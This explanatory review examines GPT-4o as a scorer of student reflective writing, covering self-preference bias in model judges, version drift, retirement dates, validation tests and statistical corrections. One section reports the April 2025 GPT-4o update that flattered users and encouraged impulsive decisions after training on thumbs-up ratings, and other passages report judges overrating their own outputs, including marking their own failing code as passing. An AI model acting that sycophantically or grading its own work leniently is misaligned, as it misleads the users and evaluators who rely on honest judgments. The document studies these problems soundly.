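Language models are good at producing the polished, well-organized prose that can create a halo. They can also write reflections that impress human markers. Wani, Liem and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*, had ChatGPT complete a fourth-year assignment at La Trobe University in Australia, in which students reflect on a work placement. A marker who didn't know the source of each text scored four AI versions and three student papers:

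| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole assignment at once | 53% |
| GPT-4, one part at a time | 70% |
| GPT-4, one part at a time, with the rubric | 80% |
| o1 Preview, one part at a time, with the rubric | 55% |
| Best student paper | 70% |

The 80% version got credit for a detailed reflection on a placement that never happened. Students had received the same rubric, so the rubric didn't give ChatGPT an unfair advantage.

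The 10-point lead is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the student papers from three grade bands, the highest being above 80%. If the best paper came from that band, the new marker gave it over 10 points less than its original grade. The study also had only one text for each way of prompting, and o1 Preview did badly with the same rubric. The abstract gives an average of 69% for the AI reflections, but the four scores average 64.5%.

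Wani and colleagues call the main model GPT-4, but they used the free version of ChatGPT, so it may have been GPT-4o. The study shows that ChatGPT can write to a reflection rubric, but people did the marking, so it doesn't test how GPT-4o would score that writing.

Teachers can't reliably filter out AI-written reflections before GPT-4o rates them. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) asked 28 educators at Imperial College London to judge four reflections each. A student wrote the opening section of each reflection, and either the same student or Microsoft's Copilot, running GPT-4, wrote the rest.

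The educators identified an average of 2.7 authors correctly, compared with the 2 expected from guessing. Those who saw only AI reflections averaged 2.13. Depending on the topic, educators recognized 36% to 64% of the AI reflections and 64% to 86% of the student ones. In an earlier dentistry study cited by Wraith and colleagues, three educators were right 85% of the time.

Across all four topics, the Imperial educators recognized 57% of AI reflections and wrongly attributed 21% of student reflections to AI. If 25 students in a class of 100 submitted AI reflections, educators with the same error rates would catch about 14 of them and wrongly suspect about 16 of the other 75.

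Many educators took spelling errors and clumsy sentences as signs that a student had written the text, and perfect grammar as a sign of AI. This helps explain their mistakes, and it puts careful writers under suspicion. The educators also associated emotions, unexpected topics and details beyond the opening section with students. These signs make more sense, but they can still mislead when a model invents convincing details.

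The AI reflections were about 30% longer on average than the student reflections. If GPT-4o scored them higher, researchers would have to work out whether the cause was length, polish, reflective content or something else about AI writing.

### Would GPT-4o overrate AI writing?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own output. It is difficult to measure because a model may choose its own answer simply because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to solve this by comparing answers of similar quality:

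1. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions.
2. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
3. Each of the 20 models chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. The researchers repeated every comparison with the order reversed and counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times.
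4. As a baseline, the model compared pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair designated as the target. The researchers counted how often the model chose the target both times.

Self-preference is the first rate minus the second. These three results show the range:

| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
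| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. More capable models weren't reliably fairer.

The baseline can't completely remove general preferences for things like length and style, although the researchers believe it does. A judge that always chose the longer answer, and also wrote the longest answers, would choose its own answer every time. In the baseline, the target would be the longer answer only about half the time, so the judge would appear to have a self-preference of about 0.5 even though it was responding only to length. The unfair advantage may matter more to a teacher than its cause.

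The study doesn't show whether GPT-4o would overrate AI reflections. None of the 20 models came from OpenAI, because the researchers excluded the families of the two models that set the quality scores.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that GPT-4o showed relatively little preference for its own outputs. This is mildly reassuring, but the task was very different from scoring reflections.

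Other studies found self-preference to be more widespread. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight newer models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and each favored its own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This comparison helps account for answer quality, but the other judges are biased too.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest test to rubric scoring. In it, 12 models checked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. The models favored their own answers less than when they chose between two answers, but about as much as when they gave a single score. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points too high compared with a panel of judges. Two Llama models were harder on their own answers than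 on those of unrelated models.

Even with objective criteria, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark code that failed a test as passing if GPT-5 had written the code. This may not be favoritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when checking the code.

Pombal and colleagues also found that a majority vote among models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together. Scoring each criterion in a separate request might therefore reduce a halo effect but leave self-preference unchanged or slightly increase it.

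All of these studies compare AI-written answers with each other. A school needs to know whether GPT-4o gives AI-written reflections higher scores than student reflections of the same quality. The most direct test would be to collect both kinds, have several people score them without knowing which are AI-written, and check whether GPT-4o's scores differ between AI and student texts that received the same human score.

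### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

Some researchers think that models, like people, judge writing better by comparing texts than by assigning scores. In comparative judgment, a rater repeatedly chooses the better of two texts, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b))

Here a and b are the estimated qualities of the two texts. If they are equal, A wins half the time, and if A is one unit better, it wins about 73% of the time.

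Kim and Jo (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, tested this on two sets of American school essays with GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor. Comparing essays raised the average weighted kappa with human scores from 0.567 to 0.674. Nearly all of the improvement came from one set:

| Essays | Average length of rubric per criterion | Kappa from rubric scores | Kappa from comparisons |
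|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 7 | 66 words | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Grade 10 | 543 words | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Comparisons may help mainly when the rubric is too vague to define the scores. But the essay sets also differed in other ways, and having GPT-4 expand the shorter rubric barely improved its scores.

The British company No More Marking uses comparative judgment to assess school writing. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that language models made "baffling errors" when the company asked them for marks, but did much better when they compared two pieces. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou, 2026), an article with chief executive Chris Wheadon, reports that the company's AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two humans agree on about 85%.

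Christodoulou and Wheadon conclude that the models value broadly the same qualities as people. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements and finds that most come from people pressing the wrong button or struggling to read bad handwriting. No More Marking's *can ai solve handwriting bias* also describes handwriting as a cause of many large disagreements. Christodoulou has not found a systematic way to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark.

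The company sells this service, and the article ends by offering readers free credits. It doesn't name the models, so the results may not apply to GPT-4o. The article does acknowledge that AI judges struggle with unusual responses, and that teachers might start teaching students to write at length if a model rewarded it. It recommends having people make 10% of the judgments, so that two people see every piece.

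Length could explain some of the evidence for the AI judges. Their scores rise with age along the expected curve, and students who do well in one session tend to do well in the next. But older children usually write more, and some children consistently write more than others, so scores based mostly on word count could show both patterns. The judges' agreement with people is better evidence, but it could also come partly from a shared preference for longer work. Comparing pieces of similar length would help settle this.

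Another limitation of comparative judgment for reflective writing is that it ranks texts without showing whether any meet a standard. If every student in a class writes a purely descriptive report, one of those reports will still come first. Kim and Jo converted the rankings to scores by stretching them over the whole scale, which worked because they had chosen essays from every score level. A teacher who did the same with an ordinary class could give a descriptive report the top score for critical reflection. To avoid this, the teacher could include reflections that people have already scored in the comparison.

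## Changes to GPT-4o and its retirement, 2024 to 2027

OpenAI has offered several models under the name GPT-4o, so any result for GPT-4o applies to the version the researchers used. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-4o*, lists three dated API snapshots, from May 13, August 6 and November 20, 2024.

A program can also request just "gpt-4o", an alias whose underlying version OpenAI can change. The alias first pointed to the May snapshot and later to the August one. One user wrote in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the switch came about a month after the August snapshot's release. A study that reports only "gpt-4o" from the second half of 2024 could therefore have used either snapshot.

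The ChatGPT app had its own version, which OpenAI kept changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates between August 12, 2024 and April 25, 2025, or about one every seven weeks. A teacher who used ChatGPT to mark weekly reflections through a 14-week course in that period would probably have used two or three versions. The notes give few details about how the versions differed, and in the August 2024 entry OpenAI writes that it can't say exactly how the responses changed. Later entries mention more natural writing (November 2024), more emojis (January 2025) and better compliance with detailed instructions (March 2025). The March change could plausibly affect how the model applies a rubric.

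Developers could use this changing version through another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI recommended other models for most API work and offered this one mainly for testing the latest chat improvements. Researchers who used it could set the temperature and the prompt but not the version. In March 2025, OpenAI planned to release that month's update as a dated API model, but its list of GPT-4o snapshots still ends with the one from November 2024.

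### The April 2025 update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, and it completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to limit the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, with paying users due to follow on April 29.

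OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Models are trained partly by rewarding good responses so that similar ones become more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

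None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

A teacher who marked essays in ChatGPT from Thursday to Tuesday could have used the old version, the new one, and the new one with revised instructions before getting the old version back. The new version flattered its user, so its effect on scores probably depended on who was using it. If a teacher mentioned that an essay seemed thin, the model might have agreed and given it a lower score. Students who pasted in their own reflections would have been more likely to get inflated scores.

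This is speculation, since OpenAI didn't discuss grading in its accounts and no published study seems to have measured the update's effect on scores. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on the day of the release that the update was available only in ChatGPT, so it shouldn't have affected studies that used a dated snapshot.

### How differently versions rate

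The best evidence that versions of GPT-4o rate differently comes from medicine. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, studied how strongly chatbots urge patients to see a doctor. Two doctors and five OpenAI models classified the same 240 chatbot answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas for three of the models, each averaged over the two doctors:

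| Chatbot that wrote the answers | Between the doctors | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o-latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Grok 3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The "latest" version agreed less with the doctors on all four sets, with an average kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. Choosing between the two models called GPT-4o affected agreement much more than choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But each kappa is based on only 60 answers, and spotting a referral in a chatbot's answer is very different from judging a student's reflection.

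Later models can be much better raters. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, had several models grade 902 answers by medical students in Paris to 12 questions about liver and digestive diseases. Each answer could get 0, 0.5 or 1. Three people graded the answers too, and their majority vote served as the standard:

| Rater | Weighted kappa with the majority vote |
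|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 |
| "GPT-4o3" | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 to 0.79 |

The ranges come from grading everything twice. "GPT-4o3" isn't the name of an OpenAI model and probably means o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The human graders agreed with each other at 0.90 to 0.92. GPT-4o's agreement with them was far lower, while o3's was close to that level. GPT-5, though newer, did slightly worse than o3. Sidali and colleagues describe their GPT-4o as the July 2025 version, which matches no dated snapshot, so it was probably whatever ChatGPT offered that month. They also put many students' answers into one prompt, which may have made some models' grading worse than others'.

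Neither study used reflective writing, and no published study seems to have scored the same student texts with all three GPT-4o snapshots. The closest comparison is the British bioscience study. When each essay was marked in a separate chat, GPT-5.1 Instant's marks were on average 4.8 out of 100 lower than GPT-4o's.

Sunkavalli tested version changes more directly, though without any OpenAI models. The 977 Brazilian essays and the prompt stayed the same, and only the model changed:

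| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their direction was inconsistent, with Claude Sonnet becoming more lenient after one update and much harsher after the next. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, scores would drop by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if both groups wrote equally well. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that checked only correlation could easily miss the change.

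Changing a model's version can affect its judgments more than changing its prompt. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review research papers and compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5. Changing the instructions or the surrounding software moved a given model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the two versions' rates differed by 43 to 79 points in every setup.

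### What changes when the version changes

A shift in the average is the easiest kind of change to correct. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a rater's score for a text with this model:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here each z is the rater's assessment of one quality, such as attention to emotions or perspective. The w's are the weights the rater gives these qualities, b is its general leniency, and g converts the result into a score on the scale. A new version of GPT-4o can change any of these.

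If only b changes, every text moves up or down together, and the school can correct the scores by recalibrating them.

If a new version changes the weight given to each criterion, some texts will change rank. Suppose one reflection deserves a 3 for emotions and a 1 for perspective, and another deserves the reverse. A version that gives emotions a weight of 0.6 and perspective 0.4 would score them 2.2 and 1.8, and swapping the weights would swap the scores. The school can't work out from the old scores alone which texts will change order, so it has to score the texts again.

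If g becomes flat, different texts get the same score. This happened when Zhang and Yang moved from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, a minor update to an open model. The new version gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. The model still wrote a specific, sensible explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. Recalibration can't fix this because the scores barely differ. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same version still distinguished between good and bad work when it reviewed computer code.

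Zhang and Yang also found that newer versions aren't always stricter. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

### The shutdown dates

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to switch or preferred its warmer style. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

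Schools with a Business, Enterprise or Edu subscription could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions and files) until April 3. Custom GPTs then moved automatically to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An essay-marking assistant that a teacher had built and tested with GPT-4o could therefore keep its name and instructions while a different model did the scoring.

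The API versions had separate dates, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the company's current shutdown list give:

| Version | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 snapshots | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 snapshot | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

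Fine-tuned models, including the South Australian school's, stop working when their base model is retired. Retraining on a newer OpenAI model is also becoming impossible, because even existing fine-tuning customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last group, although it promises at least six for generally available models. Its policy allows less time for safety or compliance concerns, and promises only three months for specialized variants such as chat or coding versions. OpenAI hasn't said that either exception applies. When it announced the retirement of the May snapshot's group, it said it was retiring older models to improve reliability and simplify developers' choices, but it gives no reason for the retirements announced in October. Two weeks before the October announcement, it gave six months' notice for GPT-5.1, so it hasn't shortened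 the notice for all its models. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this.

Moving to a newer model solves the problem only temporarily. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have lasted about 29 months. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-5.1 will have lasted about as long. At that pace, a medical school that follows students through a four-year program would need several raters, one after another.

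### What researchers can still reproduce

Naming a snapshot identifies the exact model a study used but doesn't keep that model available. Stadler and colleagues named the May 2024 snapshot, but other researchers have been unable to repeat the study's scoring through OpenAI's standard API since October 23, 2026. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can update or retire models without notice, and recommends retesting automated raters at regular intervals.

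A model can even become unavailable during a study, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Sunkavalli's after scoring the Brazilian essays but before scoring the American ones. Sunkavalli published every model's responses, the prompts and the analysis code, so other researchers can check the calculations even if they can't run a model again.

A school can keep a model indefinitely if it can download the weights, as the Cleveland team did, but that isn't an option with GPT-4o.

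### Detecting rubric drift

Rubric drift is a change over time in how a rater applies the same rubric. It can come from the model, the prompt or the people involved.

OpenAI can change part of a prompt without the teacher's knowledge, as it did in April 2025 when it revised ChatGPT's hidden instructions. Teachers can also change prompts gradually, for example by adding a sentence after a surprising score and forgetting to record the change. Keeping a dated copy of every prompt is a simple precaution. Teams that stored their prompts on OpenAI's platform had to move them because the company scheduled that feature to close on November 30, 2026.

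Human graders drift too. Sidali and colleagues had their three human graders score all 902 answers again after at least three months. The graders' weighted kappas with their own earlier scores were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98. The first grader agreed less with their own earlier scores than with either colleague in the first round (0.91 and 0.92). Some of these differences are ordinary inconsistency rather than drift, and graders would probably be less consistent on reflections than on factual answers. Drift can also be deliberate, as when the South Australian coders narrowed their definitions during the project.

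If the average reflection score in a course falls from 2.4 to 2.1 over a term, the students may be writing worse or the model may be scoring more harshly. A teacher can distinguish between these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-scored texts that the model scores at the start of the term and again at intervals. Because the texts stay the same, the model has probably changed if its scores for them also fall by 0.3.

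Rescoring the anchors with the original prompt can help show whether the model or the prompt caused the change. If the old scores return, the new prompt was responsible; otherwise, the cause is probably the model or its hidden instructions. To check for drift in the human raters, the teacher can mix some anchors into a new batch and ask the raters to score them without seeing the earlier scores.

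The number of anchors determines how small a change the teacher can detect. In Sunkavalli's data, the effect of a new version varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. The margin of error for the average change is about:

1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of anchors)

With 20 anchors, this is 21 to 46 points. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change in Claude Opus took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

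Frequent checks also create false alarms. If nothing changes, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently in each of 14 weeks, has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a common method, which reruns such a test after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the rater has changed. The gap is the model's score for an anchor minus the human score, converted to a common scale. To detect a harsher rater, the calculation starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each anchor:

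new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (usual gap − latest gap))

If the rater hasn't changed, the stake doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. If the rater becomes harsher, the latest gaps tend to be lower than usual and the stake grows. Detecting leniency as well requires a second stake and a threshold of 40 for each. Li tested the method on a real change from one Gemini model to another, and it detected the change in all 60 runs. A teacher who marks only a few batches a year could instead plan a small number of checks and use a stricter threshold for each.

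The teacher needs to compare the ranking and spread of the scores as well as the average gap, because a new version can reorder texts or give nearly all of them the same score without moving the average much. The anchors should also resemble the students' work. In Zhang and Yang's test of Gemma, another open model, the new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the larger collection, and the 0.11 difference could have been due to chance.

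Anchors can also link GPT-4o's scores to those of its replacement. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, though their scores for individual essays still differed. A school can use texts that GPT-4o has already scored if it kept both the texts and the scores. GPT-4o can score additional texts only until January 14, 2027.

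### The EU's rules for systems that evaluate learning

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in education as high-risk, including those whose results steer a student's learning, with exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. High-risk systems have to keep logs, allow human oversight and perform consistently throughout their life cycle, which makes drift a legal as well as a scientific concern. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. GPT-4o's last general-purpose snapshots will have been retired for more than ten months by then, so in practice the duties will apply to systems that use other models.

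## Checking GPT-4o against human coders before relying on its scores

Rescoring a fixed set of texts can show whether GPT-4o has changed, but not whether it was good enough initially. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a French study that checked whether the model was good enough before using its scores.

Olivier Clerc and colleagues tested a two-hour lesson on how AI chatbots work and fail, which 76 of 116 middle-school students attended. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help and wrote the answers in their own words. GPT-4o scored each answer as incorrect (0), partly correct (1) or correct (2). It also rated chatbot responses to the prompts the researchers suggested to students, some of which were deliberately vague. Neither kind of text is reflective writing, but the same check against human coders would work for reflections.

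People first rated a random sample of about 10% of the texts. GPT-4o rated the rest only after it had met criteria that the researchers had set beforehand, which made it harder for them to settle for whatever agreement they happened to get. These are the Krippendorff's alphas:

| What GPT-4o rated | Humans only | With GPT-4o included |
|---|---|---|
| Students' science answers | 0.740 | 0.752 |
| Chatbot responses to the prompts | 0.763 | 0.825 |

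The students wrote 696 answers, so the first row is based on about 70 of them. Adding GPT-4o didn't visibly lower agreement, but an increase of 0.012 in a sample that small doesn't show that it was better than the human raters. By Krippendorff's thresholds, the human alpha of 0.740 also supports only tentative conclusions.

### The held-out annotator test

The second criterion came from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test asks whether a model matches a group of coders at least as well as one of the group's own members does. It has five steps:

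1. At least three people and the model score the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 texts.
2. The researchers hold out one person, here called Anna. For each text, they work out what share of the other coders gave the same score as Anna, and what share gave the same score as the model. (For scores on a continuous scale, they measure the distance instead.)
3. The model gets a point for every text on which it matches the others at least as well as Anna does. Anna gets a point whenever she matches them at least as well as the model. If they tie, both get a point.
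4. A significance test checks whether the model's share of points is higher than Anna's share minus an allowance, called ε.
5. The researchers repeat this for every coder and adjust for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

The allowance depends on how much cheaper the model is than the human coders. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained coders such as students, and 0.1 for online crowdworkers.

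Suppose GPT-4o and Anna score 100 reflections. They tie on 65, GPT-4o matches the other coders better on 15, and Anna does on 20. GPT-4o's share of points is 0.80 and Anna's is 0.85. The test statistic is:

t = (Anna's share − GPT-4o's share − ε) / standard error

With a standard error of 0.059, an allowance of 0.2 gives a t of about −2.5, so GPT-4o wins, but an allowance of 0.1 gives a t of about −0.8, which is not significant. The choice of allowance can therefore decide the result, and GPT-4o can "win" against a human coder who did slightly better.

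In the French study, GPT-4o won against every held-out person on both tasks. The paper concludes that GPT-4o "outperformed" the human raters on the chatbot responses, but that follows only if the allowance was zero, and the main text doesn't give its value.

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o without giving it examples on ten collections of texts and images, and it passed on six. One collection covered the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, which people had judged on ten criteria. All six models in the study did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four other criteria, and the hard criteria often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A medical school using REFLECT should therefore test GPT-4o on each criterion separately, since it might pass on the description of the dilemma and fail on attention to emotions.

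### What passing doesn't show

A passing result, like any agreement figure, applies only to the setup that produced it. Researchers who used a sample to refine the prompt need to test GPT-4o on new texts.

The test also can't show that the coders are right, since a model that shares their biases will pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with careless coders, and they ask researchers to report how well the human coders agree with each other next to every result.

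A rater can also get a misleading pass when most of the human scores are the same. On one criterion for judging summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time. The small open model Mistral 7B passed because it also gave the top score to nearly everything. Across all the criteria, its scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.12. A rater of the Estonian essays could likewise miss most of the few deep ones and still pass.

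The original test requires the same coders to score every text in the sample, but large courses usually divide the texts among many markers. A newer version, presented in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), needs at least three human scores per text, which can come from any coders. It repeatedly draws three scores for each text, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much alpha falls. By default, the test allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by a tenth, so if the human alpha is 0.74, the mixed panel's alpha can be as low as about 0.71.

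In simulations with known correct labels, this version accepted more good models than the original did, while wrongly accepting bad ones at the same rate. About 100 texts were often enough. But when agreement between the human coders (alpha) was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

They also show that a model can pass overall while disagreeing with one group of people. Four models passed on a set of conversations that people had rated for safety. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. These were groups of raters, but a pooled result could just as easily hide errors on one group of writers.

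### Correcting an average

Teachers mostly care about individual scores, but researchers more often want an average or a comparison, such as the share of students who reflect deeply. A rater that passes the test can still get these wrong, because errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out over thousands of texts. Adding more texts only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study whose automated labels were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

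Suppose GPT-4o labels 2,000 reflections and calls 60% of them deep. A human and GPT-4o then both code 200 other reflections, chosen at random from the same course:

| | Human: deep | Human: not deep |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: deep | 48% | 12% |
| GPT-4o: not deep | 4% | 36% |

They agree on 84% of the texts, and kappa is about 0.68, which many studies would consider good enough. But GPT-4o calls a reflection deep when the human doesn't three times as often as the reverse, so its share is too high by 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract this error:

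corrected share = GPT-4o's share − (share only GPT-4o calls deep − share only the human calls deep)

= 60% − (12% − 4%) = 52%

The 95% interval has to include the uncertainty in both numbers:

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 200 + variance of GPT-4o's labels / 2,000)

The error for a reflection is 1 if only GPT-4o calls it deep, −1 if only the human does, and 0 if they agree. The variance of the errors is therefore 0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The variance of GPT-4o's labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This gives:

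0.52 ± 1.96 × √(0.1536 / 200 + 0.24 / 2,000) ≈ 0.52 ± 0.058

The corrected estimate is 52%, with an interval of about 46% to 58%. Without the correction, the interval would have been 58% to 62%, which is narrower and lies entirely above the corrected estimate.

GPT-4o's 2,000 labels narrow the interval only slightly. The 200 human codes alone would give an interval of about 45% to 59%. Matching the corrected interval without GPT-4o would take about 280 human codes, so its labels add about as much precision as 80 more human codes. Labeling a million more reflections with GPT-4o would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 reflections to measure its errors, but a more accurate model would help a lot.

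If a model is bad enough, this correction can give a wider interval than the human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight, which falls toward zero when they are uninformative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.64, and the margin shrinks from 5.8 to 5.2 points.

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, extends the idea to regressions, where researchers relate the scores to things like a student's year or course. The human codes a random part of the same collection, and every text gets a corrected score:

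- If only the model has scored the text, it keeps the predicted score.
- If the human has also coded it, the corrected score is the prediction + (human score − prediction) / probability of choosing that text for human coding.

Suppose the human codes one reflection in ten. If GPT-4o calls a reflection deep (1) and the human doesn't (0), the corrected score is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. That makes no sense as a grade for one student, but the reflection also represents about nine others that nobody checked. Over the whole collection, the corrected scores average out to what the human would have given. In the full method, a second model first predicts the human code from GPT-4o's label and other information about the text.

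Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 collections of labeled texts, using the open model Flan-UL2. The model was 78% accurate on misinformation, but the uncorrected confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 human codes and the correction, the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

Correcting for GPT-4o's errors depends on hand-coding a random sample of reflections. If a teacher codes the first 200 to arrive, and the keenest students submit early, the measured error may not apply to the rest. Error measured on last year's class may not apply to this year's either. The method also treats the human codes as correct, but a single coder may misjudge depth of reflection.

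The number of human-scored samples a study needs depends on the criterion. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that language models often scored traits such as grammar more harshly than people did, and that very small human-scored sets were enough to detect this. Higher-order traits, which probably include depth of reflection, usually needed much larger sets.

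Even so, the savings in human coding can be worthwhile. *More power to you* (2023) reanalyzed an education trial with 1,361 pieces of student writing, using human scores for a random third and a machine-learning model's predictions for all of them. The researchers could have reached the same main conclusions with far fewer human scores.

### How a bias can create a false effect

Comparisons between groups may look safer than averages, since a rater that is equally generous to everyone leaves the difference unchanged. The trouble starts when the errors differ between the groups:

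measured effect = true effect + (average error in group 1 − average error in group 2)

Suppose a school gives half its students a workshop on reflective writing. Afterward, the workshop group writes 350 words on average and the others write 250, but human raters find the reflections equally deep. As in the earlier example of length bias, GPT-4o gives 0.3 points for each extra 100 words that the human raters wouldn't:

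| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 250 words | 350 words |
| Human average | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o average | 1.85 | 2.15 |

According to GPT-4o's scores, the workshop raised depth by 0.3 points. With 150 students in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8, the p-value would be about 0.001, so the school would have strong statistical evidence for an effect that doesn't exist.

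GPT-4o scores one group 0.15 points too low and the other 0.15 points too high, so its average error over all the students is zero, and a standard check for severity or leniency would miss the problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) proves the same point algebraically for studies that replace survey participants with language models.

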